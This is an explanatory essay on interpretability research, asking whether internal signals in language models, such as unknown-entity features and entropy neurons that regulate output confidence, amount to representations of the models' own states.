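# Self-monitoring signals inside language models and whether they are metarepresentations

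## What are self-monitoring signals, and what would make one a metarepresentation?

A large language model learns from text to predict the next piece of text. For each prediction it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Some activations vary with how much the model has learned about the subject, how confident its prediction is, or whether its answer will turn out to be right. These are called self-monitoring signals, though the name implies only a correlation. Researchers disagree about whether any of them is also a metarepresentation, which is a representation about another representation. The question is whether the signals are more like a fuel gauge, which a driver uses as information about the level in the tank, or like the float valve in a cistern, which moves with the water level but only shuts off the water.

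*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. When the researchers asked the chat version about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, it declined to answer. They had already found a feature, a particular pattern in the model's activations, that becomes active on this name. It is also active on other invented names, such as the player "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A second feature is active on the names of real players, films and songs. When the researchers strengthened this second feature during the question about Wilson Brown, the model made up an answer instead of declining.

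The feature that was active on "Wilson Brown" may mean "I do not know this person", which would make it a metarepresentation because it would be about the model's own store of facts. It may instead mean "this name is rare", which is about the world, or at least the model's training text, and would be equally true whichever model processed the name. Or it may mean nothing and only be a causal link between unfamiliar names and refusals, like the cable between a brake lever and a brake.

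The experiment is consistent with all of these readings. Ferrando and colleagues counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The feature therefore correlates with what this model can recall, but what a model can recall also correlates with how famous the subject is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly only 5 per cent of the time for subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views. To distinguish between the readings, we need to know what a feature is, how researchers find one, and what they can do to it.

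### From tokens to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which fetch information from the current and earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on the current position alone. Neither of them overwrites the stream. They add to it, so that the final state is a plain sum, which *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes out in full and which comes to this:

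final state = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, that output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, and a researcher can add or subtract a vector directly.

Neurons are the units inside an MLP. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream and then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by that number. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

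pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

How spread out these probabilities are is their entropy, here in bits:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model is choosing among only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.64 bits. Halving every logit changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and raises the entropy to 1.2 bits. So a component can flatten the distribution, making the model's output less certain, without changing which token is most likely. Anyone with the probabilities can calculate the entropy from outside the model, and a flat distribution does not by itself show that any part of the model has registered the flatness.

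### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the whole activation space instead. A feature is a direction that corresponds to some interpretable property, and it is active to the extent that the residual stream points that way. The usual tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what to look for is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train separately on a model's activations. It splits an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations a(x), and then rebuilds x from them:

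a(x) = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a(x)·W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each row of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalises the number of features active at once, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few features out of thousands (16,384 for one layer in a set of autoencoders that Google released for Gemma 2). A human then looks at the text on which a feature is active and gives it a name, which is a hypothesis. The name "unknown-entity feature" suggests one reading of the Wilson Brown case, and "rare-name feature" would have suggested another.

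A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, chosen and labelled by the researcher, from a model's activations. A linear probe learns one direction w and scores each activation x by w·x. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of an English-to-French translation model. To test whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, a researcher collects activations from that layer, labels each as English or French, and trains the probe until its error settles. A low error means that the activations differ systematically between the two languages. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, the score depends on the choice of probe and examples as well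 as on the model.

### Why readable information may go unused

Probes and autoencoders show what an observer can read out of a model. To learn what the model does with it, researchers have to interfere. In steering, they add a chosen direction d, multiplied by some strength α, to the residual stream, and watch the output:

x ← x + αd

This is how the model came to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Ablation removes a direction. Ferrando and colleagues did it by altering every weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream, so that no component could write along d any more (here d is a row vector of length one):

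W ← W − W dᵀ d

In patching, a researcher runs the model on a prompt with a known name and on one with an unknown name, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second output moves towards the first. If the outputs then match, the copied activation carried everything that made them differ.

A probe can decode information from a direction that the model can do without. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on which bracket opened last. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, and on the harder versions of the task their readings correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Ablating the direction that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single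 attention link, from the closing bracket back to its opener, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random link reduced it by about one. But interventions on the vectors that determine where attention goes showed that the depth and distance information did help to set up that link. An ablation that changes nothing therefore shows that the model can manage without a direction in that place, but not that the information is unused.

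The gap also appears in models of a more typical size. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed the direction of a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" output is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. When the model was instructed to answer falsely, ablating these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of its answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features did, however, greatly change the probe's reading.

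Showing that an activation has a causal effect does not settle what information it carries. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that flipped the predicted count when patched, although probes could recover little about the count from them. Similarly, in the Wilson Brown example, steering shows that the companion feature can push the model from refusing to answering, but this is compatible with the feature meaning "I know him", "he is famous" or nothing.

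### First-order states, modulation and metarepresentation

Machine-learning researchers call almost any internal activation a representation. That usage would make the question about self-monitoring signals trivial, so a narrower one is needed, and Yetman offers a workable one. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in matters involving z, and R is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman proposes these conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. They don't require consciousness; his standard examples are cognitive maps and feature detectors, which operate without their owner's awareness.

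Yetman lets z be anything. In most discussions of language models, z is a fact about the text or the world, and a state with that kind of content is a first-order state. "Paris is the capital of France" and "this name is rare" are both first-order content. When z is itself a representation inside the system, the state is a metarepresentation, with content such as "my answer was a guess" or "I have no facts about this person". A metarepresentation need not take the form of a sentence or be accurate.

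A component modulates a system if it responds to a state by changing what the system does, without representing that state. A float valve modulates the flow of water in this sense. Suppose a model retrieves almost nothing when it tries to recall Wilson Brown's birth date, the resulting activation is weak, and some neuron responds to weak activations by raising the logits of "Unfortunately". The model then declines to answer exactly when it lacks the facts. This behavior is useful and even looks modest, but it doesn't require the model to have any state with the content "I lack the facts".

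The distinction matters for strong notions of introspection, which require a system to represent its own states and not just put them into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) includes such a representation among its criteria for an introspective report. The distinction also matters for higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold roughly that a mental state is conscious when its owner represents itself as being in that state. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon et al., 2026) treats self-monitoring in language models as preliminary evidence for HOT-3, an indicator of consciousness from those theories, but other researchers dispute the evidence.

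### Two arguments that are too quick

Every transformer layer after the first takes as input the states that earlier layers produced. If a second-order process is one that operates on the system's own states, then the architecture alone makes all of these layers second-order.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this would make every task introspective. A model that labels a film review as positive must read the label off its hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representations of sentiment. Whether a computation is second-order depends on what its result represents. A layer that turns a representation of France into one of Paris operates on a representation, but its result represents a city, not another representation.

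The other quick argument starts from correlation: the feature is active when the model lacks facts about a person and quiet when it has them, so it represents the lack. Here the trouble is that carrying information is very cheap. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable Y reduces uncertainty about another, X:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. It is above zero whenever X and Y are statistically dependent, and it is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. If carrying information were enough for representation, the model's missing facts would represent the feature just as much as the feature represents them. States also carry information about many things they don't represent.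 Yetman observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works but is not a map of the ink. Similarly, the unknown-entity feature presumably carries information about page views, how often the name appeared in the training text, and whether any other model would recognise it. Calling the feature a representation of this model's ignorance therefore requires a reason for choosing that correlate over the others.

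### A rule that prints "my activations were altered"

Both mistakes are easier to see in an example from Singh and colleagues. It concerns experiments in which researchers steer a model and then ask it whether anyone has tampered with its activations. A hypothetical rule could measure the norm of a hidden state (its length as a vector) and print "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold.

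Such a rule could work very well. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, and a large added vector usually makes the total longer. In the Gemma experiments, Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the residual stream. If one of these is at right angles to the stream, the new length is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 times the old one. A threshold at 1.5 times the usual length would catch every such case, and it would raise no false alarms so long as ordinary text never produces vectors that long. A transformer could contain the same rule as a circuit in which a feature that is active on long vectors directly raises the probability of the sentence.

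This rule resembles self-knowledge in several ways. Its reports are true and in the first person. Each is caused by an event inside the model that no reader of the prompt could detect, so the rule has what Singh and colleagues call privileged access, and they accept that it is sensitive to the model's own processing. Yet a description that mentions only lengths and thresholds fully explains the rule's behaviour. The words "my activations" come from a sentence that somebody attached to the output, and the mechanism would be the same if that sentence were "the soup is ready".

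They connect this with what the philosopher William Ramsey calls the job description challenge. Calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal link does not. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and closes a switch. The bending and the switch account for everything the strip does, so saying that it represents the temperature explains nothing more, unless another part of the system uses the strip as a stand-in for temperature.

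Singh and colleagues borrow an idea from programming. An ordinary program only uses its stored values. A reflective program can also get a description of a stored value and use that description to choose its next step. For example, it can double x, but it can also check what kind of value x holds and do something else if the answer is unexpected. Transformers always use their hidden states, and the second-order condition concerns whether they ever also describe them in this sense.

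The comparison is more useful for defining a metarepresentation than for finding one. A programming language's rules distinguish the call that returns a description from the call that returns the value. A transformer has no such distinction built in. Any descriptions of its own states would be vectors in the same residual stream as everything else, and a researcher would have to infer from their behaviour that they were descriptions. Singh and colleagues say that they have no criterion that would test directly for second-order computation, partly because philosophers do not agree on what makes any state a representation of another.

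They name some properties that would strengthen the case, rather than a criterion. A signal should generalise in a way that fits its supposed content, so a signal meaning "my processing is abnormal" should be active across many kinds of abnormality, not only for one kind of steering at one layer. Later processes should use the signal as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer or adjust confidence. The supposed content should also be distinguishable from the cue that triggers the signal. The norm rule fails badly on this last point because it tracks only the vector's length. It flags tampering when ordinary text produces an unusually long vector, and it misses tampering that rotates the vector without changing its length.

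### The four tests

Four tests that can be applied to any self-monitoring signal come from this material and an older literature on mental representation. The main philosophical source is Harding (2023), *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She gives three criteria for when a component of a model represents a property: the component carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the component could in principle misrepresent the property.

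| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-specific information test | Does the signal carry information about this model that the input, or another model reading it, does not give? | The privileged-access condition of Singh and colleagues |
| Use test | Do later computations use the signal as information about the model's own processing? | Singh and colleagues; in a weaker form, Harding and Yetman |
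| Cue test | Does the signal follow the state it is said to represent when the usual cue for that state is removed or faked? | Singh and colleagues; Yetman discusses a parallel problem with probes |
| Error test | Can the signal be wrong about the model's state, and does that explain a failure? | Harding and earlier philosophy of representation |

The tests do not define metarepresentation. Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory and does not treat them as necessary and sufficient conditions. Singh and colleagues describe the properties on their list as evidence that further findings can overturn. Philosophers also disagree about how much a state must do to count as a metarepresentation. A signal that passes all four tests is a good candidate, but there may still be a case for counting one that fails some of them.

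The self-specific information test compares the internal signal with a rival predictor that has only publicly available information. The predictor may be a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them, or a different model that reads the same prompt. If it predicts the original model's successes and failures as well as the internal signal does, the signal may amount to a judgement that anyone could make about the question. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter version from Song and colleagues, in which the signal must predict better than any outside process that needs no more computation than the model does. For the athlete features, the most useful test cases would be people whom one model can answer questions about and another cannot. A person's fame is the same for both models, so a signal that means "I do not know this person" should differ between them, but a signal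 for rarity should not.

The norm rule shows that passing this test is not enough. A signal that fails it may still be about the model, just as your sense of never having heard of Wilson Brown is about you even if a friend could predict it. But failing removes the reason to prefer that description to the simpler one, that the signal is about the question.

The use test is partly derived from Harding's criterion but is stricter. She requires the system to use the information for its task; the use test also requires the system to use it as information about the model. Yetman makes a similar demand with another example involving the map of Toronto. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not as information about streets. Likewise, a refusal alone is weak evidence, because a direct link from odd names to refusals would also produce it. A single link would be a less plausible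 explanation if the signal also lowered the model's stated confidence, made it hedge, and led it to look something up. It would be less plausible still if one change to the signal shifted all of these together in the direction expected from its content.

The cue test deliberately breaks a correlation. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on an early Llama model's activations for true and false statements, and got accuracies between 72 and 97 per cent. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones. Yetman does not think this makes probes worthless, since a state that tracks a close correlate of a property still carries some information about that property. The distinction matters more for metarepresentation,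 because "rare name" and "name I have no facts about" are close correlates, and whether a signal is a metarepresentation depends on which of them it tracks.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared famous athletes, obscure real ones and invented ones in Bielik, a family of Polish language models, using a measure of how dispersed the activations are. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the measure separated famous from obscure real athletes at 0.97 or better, so it was not just responding to made-up strings. But it also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones, at between 0.70 and 0.82, which a pure signal of familiarity should not do. It may have partly reflected how plausible a name looks, or a faint familiarity with names of that form. Even the clearer result, for famous against obscure athletes, doesn't distinguish familiarity from the model's own knowledge. Separating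 those would take names that are familiar to the model but attached to no facts it can recall, or rare names about which it happens to know a good deal. A signal that stands for missing knowledge should also generalise, tracking that knowledge gap when the questions change from athletes to films, and to kinds of question that nobody used in finding the signal.

The error test goes back to an old puzzle about information. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that p only if p is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Most philosophers want a theory of representation to allow for error, because false beliefs explain what people do as much as true ones. Harding wants the same for language models, because their failures are often what needs explaining.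 If a signal means "I know this person", it should sometimes be active when the model knows nothing about the person, and the model should then give a confident wrong answer.

Yetman objects to making this a requirement. A correct map will mislead a user who holds it upside down, and a map that is wrong about everything except the motorways will serve a driver who never leaves them. Success and failure depend on both the representation and the procedure that uses it, so neither shows by itself whether the representation is correct. The same problem arises for self-monitoring signals. Suppose a model invents a birth date for an obscure player who shares a name with a famous one, and its known-entity feature was active throughout. If the feature means "I know this person", it was wrong, and its error explains the invention. If it means "this name is familiar", it was right, and the fault lies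 in a later step that treats familiar names as safe to answer about. The model's output is the same in both cases, and only the cue test can distinguish them. An error is therefore weak evidence until there is independent reason to think that the signal was about the model.

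## Do neurons that regulate output entropy represent uncertainty?

In the last layer of many language models, a few neurons, called entropy neurons, flatten or sharpen the output distribution while mostly preserving the ranking of the tokens. They are natural candidates for a self-monitoring signal because a model that registered its own uncertainty would have an obvious use for them. Researchers have worked out in some detail how these neurons affect the output. Whether the neurons represent uncertainty depends mainly on what activates them, and researchers know much less about that.

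### Large neurons with almost no effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (*VISIT*, 2023) came across such neurons while diagramming the flow of information in GPT-2. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active (out of 4,096) more than 85 per cent of the time. The vectors that these neurons add to the residual stream were exceptionally long, but the unembedding matrix mapped them to a nearly uniform distribution over tokens. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they might supply a constant bias.

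Weight decay, a part of training that penalises large weights, should shrink any large weight that does nothing useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore looked through the neurons with the longest output vectors. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the fifteenth-longest output vector in the model, yet its effect varied less from one logit to another than that of any other neuron. This was puzzling because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so an effect with no variation would not change the output probabilities.

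When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values, the entropy of the output rose steeply while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Twenty randomly chosen neurons had no comparable effect. A neuron in the previous layer, whose output vector pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.89), lowered the entropy. They compared this to the temperature setting, which users adjust to make a model's output more or less random. They also warned that setting an activation by hand does not show that the model uses the neuron as a general mechanism for uncertainty, and they found cases where raising the activation lowered the entropy.

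### How a vector's length changes the model's confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how a neuron can do this. Between the last layer and the unembedding matrix W_U there is one more step, called LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream x to a standard size:

logits = W_U · LN(x)

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / σ(x)

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the numbers in x, which is proportional to the length of x once its mean has been subtracted. (LayerNorm also has a tiny constant under the division and some learned parameters, which researchers usually merge into the neighbouring matrices. Llama models use a variant that skips the subtraction.)

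The other ingredient is a set of directions that W_U almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, W_U maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits. Singular value decomposition, W_U = UΣVᵀ, finds 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream and a number for each, which says how strongly W_U stretches a vector along it. These numbers drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. The remaining dozen or so form an effective null space, meaning that a vector inside it has almost no direct effect on any logit. If V₀ holds these directions, the share of a neuron's output vector w that falls inside the null space is

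ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues picked out in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively into this space. Suppose that x already has a mean of zero, that z are the logits it would produce alone, and that a neuron adds a vector n from the null space, also with a mean of zero. Then W_U·n is close to zero, and

new logits ≈ W_U·x / σ(x + n) = z · σ(x) / σ(x + n)

So the neuron multiplies every logit by the same factor. If n is perpendicular to x and √3 times as long, x + n is √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long as x. LayerNorm then divides by twice as much, which halves all the logits. In the results below for the earlier three-token example, entropy is now in nats, using natural logarithms, and the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

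| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Entropy | 0.44 nats | 0.83 nats |
| Loss if the first token was correct | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Loss if the third token was correct | 4.14 | 2.41 |

The top token stays the same, but the model gives it a lower probability. The neuron raises the loss by 0.27 nats if the top token is correct and lowers it by 1.73 nats if the third token is correct.

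The arithmetic may also explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw the opposite effect. The squared length of the combined vector is ‖x‖² + 2x·n + ‖n‖², and the middle term is negative if the stream already points against n. A small n then shortens the vector and lowers the output entropy. The same neuron can therefore raise or lower the entropy, depending on what else is in the null space.

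A null space looks wasteful because the model could have used those directions to distinguish tokens. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout contributes to it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which encourages redundancy. When they compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

### Freezing LayerNorm, and removing it

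If this account is right, the neurons should lose most of their influence when σ can't change. For each neuron in the last layer, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average, which turns x into a slightly different vector x′, and measured how much the loss changed. This is the neuron's total effect. They then made the same replacement but kept σ at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect through W_U:

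total effect = average of |loss(W_U · LN(x)) − loss(W_U · LN(x′))|

direct effect = the same, but with x′ divided by σ(x) in place of σ(x′)

share through LayerNorm = 1 − direct effect / total effect

This share would be 1 for the idealised neuron in the table, because its vector has no effect without a change of scale. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small were about equal, while the direct effects of the entropy neurons were much smaller than their total effects. The share for entropy neurons was about 80 per cent in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. It was only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so most of those neurons' effect goes directly through the logits and the account fits them less well.

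Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a more drastic test for a different purpose. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models because it obscures how much each component contributes to the output. They replaced σ(x), which a model calculates separately for each vector, with a fixed average, one LayerNorm step at a time, and briefly retrained the model after each replacement. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as before, with a loss between 0.03 and 0.1 nats higher on filtered test data.

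In GPT-2 Medium, the same three entropy neurons stood out before and after LayerNorm was removed, with large output vectors that pointed mostly into the null space. In the original model, ablating all three reduced the entropy by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the model without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither. A control model that had the same amount of retraining but kept its LayerNorm still showed the effect, though more weakly. The neurons' effect therefore depends on the division by σ, at least in this model. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, ablating the top three neurons shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models, so the signature in the weights does not determine whether a neuron raises or lowers confidence.

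Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. The results for GPT-2 Small suggest that entropy neurons don't account for the whole difference. Ablating the top three neurons in the control version brought its entropy down to that of the version without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 nats in the loss remained. Entropy neurons also aren't the only components that adjust confidence. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked calibration (the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right) across the layers of several open models, and found that the upper layers as a group correct the model's confidence.

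### Does hedging require detecting mistakes?

Stolfo and colleagues describe the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, as a hedging mechanism. When they prevented its activation from rising above average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had made a confident but wrong prediction. In one web page, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes". A different token followed, and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had the same pattern of effects.

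Flattening a distribution always raises the loss a little when the top token is right and lowers it a lot when an unlikely token turns up. The neuron in the table above produces this pattern without detecting anything, so the pattern does not show that a neuron detects when the model is about to make a mistake. To show that, researchers would have to find that the neuron is more active on wrong predictions than on right ones when the distributions are equally peaked beforehand.

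Ordinary training is enough to explain why a model would learn to hedge. Confident mistakes incur a high loss, so any adjustment that brings the model's probabilities closer to its actual success rate will lower the loss on average. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops this into a theory that predicts calibration in models trained only to predict text, but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training pressure acts on the output probabilities, so it favors a component that corrects them whether or not that component represents why they need correcting.

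Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, last-layer neurons that adjust confidence in a different way. When a model has little information about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in general. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, they confirmed that the output is closer to these overall frequencies when its entropy is high. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the mean to get a direction in the space of logits. Token frequency neurons move the logits along this direction. Holding the logits constant along it removed much of these neurons' effect on the loss, just as freezing σ did for entropy neurons.

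One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer, moves the output towards the overall token frequencies and usually lowers the model's confidence. It does this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. When the text repeats itself, however, the neuron becomes more active and raises the model's confidence. Its activation therefore can't simply mean "be less confident". Its effect on confidence depends on the context, while its adjustment to common and rare tokens stays the same.

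### What makes entropy neurons active?

The best evidence comes from repeated text. Models have attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mr. Smith" appears in a text, they make "Smith" more likely after the next "Mr." Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens from web pages and gave each to GPT-2 Small twice in a row. In the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, as expected, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. Neuron 2378 became much more active, and when they held its activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy dropped by up to 70 per cent. With naturally occurring repeats of six tokens, the drop was up to 20 per cent.

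To test whether induction heads cause this, they forced chosen heads to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches them off. Switching off the most important head reduced neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Also switching off two more brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect.

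An induction head could be sending the neuron a prediction of a specific token, or only a signal that the text is repeating. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average over many repeated passages. This average keeps what is common to all repeats but contains no information about the particular token that comes next. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of what it gets from this head seems to be a general signal of repetition.

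The rest of the path is less clear. Adding the head's average output during the first copy, where nothing repeats, barely raised the activation, so the head's signal is not enough on its own. The head's direct contribution to most of the entropy neurons was often negative, even though switching the head off lowered their activation. Other components in later layers must reverse the signal, and Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these may also detect duplicated tokens. Nobody has traced such a path for ordinary text without repetition, so most of the neurons' activity remains unexplained.

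*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same connection in newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It selected 0.07% to 0.2% of last-layer neurons, choosing those that had little effect on the logits and a large share of their output vectors in the null space. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons had shorter output vectors than the others, so the unusual length that led to the original discovery does not reliably identify entropy neurons.

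Tighidet and colleagues then gave the models prompts that contradict what the models have learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could copy "Italy", recall "France" or give another answer. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. But setting these neurons to their average values changed the kind of answer in only 0.1 to 1 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. That was more than for most random groups of neurons, and in several models a disproportionate number of the changes were from another answer to the copied one. In Llama 3 8B, for example, 6.2 per cent of these other answers changed to the copied one, compared with 0.2 per cent when random groups of neurons were set to their averages. In Mistral 7B, none of these other answers changed to the copied one.

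These changes are also hard to attribute to the LayerNorm mechanism. The models always gave their most likely answer, and dividing every logit by the same number does not change which is largest, ignoring small fixed offsets that some models add afterwards. A neuron that only rescaled the logits therefore could not switch an answer from "France" to "Italy". The switches must come mainly from the direct effect the neurons still have on particular logits. The result supports a link between entropy neurons and repeated text, but it provides little evidence about how the neurons regulate confidence.

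### A control knob, the next token or the model itself?

An entropy neuron may adjust the model's confidence without representing anything, it may represent the next token as hard to predict, or it may represent the model's own uncertainty, which would make it a metarepresentation.

Repeated text is a problem for both representational readings. In the second copy of a passage, the next token is easy to predict, and the model is confident and usually right. If neuron 2378 meant "the next token is unpredictable" or "I am uncertain", it should become less active there, but it becomes more active. A defender could change the content to "I am probably more confident than I should be", which would make sense in ordinary text, where a repeated phrase may well continue differently. But "this text is repeating" explains the same activity, and that is a first-order content that any reader could check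 against the text. Neuron 2870, another entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, fits the unpredictability reading better. It is most active in the first few tokens of a repeat, when it is still unclear whether the repetition will continue, and it raises the entropy there. Even so, that uncertainty could be about the text alone.

The self-specific information test would separate these readings, but no published experiment on entropy neurons has applied it. As with the athletes, the test would be useful where two models differ, such as on an obscure poem that only one has memorised. A neuron that represents the model's own uncertainty should track that difference even after researchers control for everything visible in the text, including repetition.

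The experiment with the averaged head output comes closest to the cue test. It preserved the general cue of repetition but removed the head's information about the next token, and the neuron's activation stayed high. This suggests that the neuron responds more to the cue than to the strength of the model's prediction. The experiment is not decisive, because other induction heads were still working and may have kept the prediction strong.

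Entropy neurons in the last layer fail the use test most clearly, because only LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix come after that layer's MLP. No attention head reads the residual stream at that point, so later positions can access the neuron's output only through the token that the model produces. LayerNorm is a fixed operation that divides by the vector's length, whether an entropy neuron or strong evidence for one particular token made the vector long, much like the rule from the previous section that reported tampering whenever a vector was too long. The model therefore cannot use the neuron's activity as information about itself, for instance to look for more evidence or change its answer. Other components could in principle use the output of a neuron one layer earlier, such as the opposing one that Gurnee and colleagues found, but nobody has shown that they do. Such a simple control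 signal could still have content about the output distribution, depending on how much one requires of a representation, which a later section discusses.

Errors don't give the representational readings much support. Neuron 2378 raises output entropy during exact repeats, where the model would do better without the increase. One could call this a false alarm about overconfidence. One could equally say that the neuron's effect is tuned to ordinary text, in which repeats are less reliable, and that an exact copy is an unusual case. On the second reading, the neuron is poorly adjusted for exact copies but needn't be mistaken about anything, like a valve that lets through too much water.

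The evidence therefore best supports the view that these neurons control output entropy without representing uncertainty. Gurnee and colleagues classed them among what they call action mechanisms, components better understood by what they do than by what they represent, and compared them to motor neurons. The LayerNorm experiments strengthen this view because they account for most of the neurons' effect in several models without appeal to uncertainty. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise treats the neurons as evidence about output calibration and looks elsewhere for the source of the confidence a model states.

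### Could the uncertainty be represented further upstream?

Something has to control the activity of these neurons, and it could be a representation of the model's uncertainty. Larger models show signs of one. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped the activations of Llama 3.1 70B at layer 21 of 80 by the entropy of the model's upcoming prediction. The group averages formed an orderly curve, so the entropy can be read from the activations long before the last layer. But steering the model along the curve hardly changed the entropy of its output. This is another example of the gap between information that can be read from a model and information that the model uses. It counts against the obvious explanation that the model estimates its entropy in the middle layers and then adjusts it at the end.

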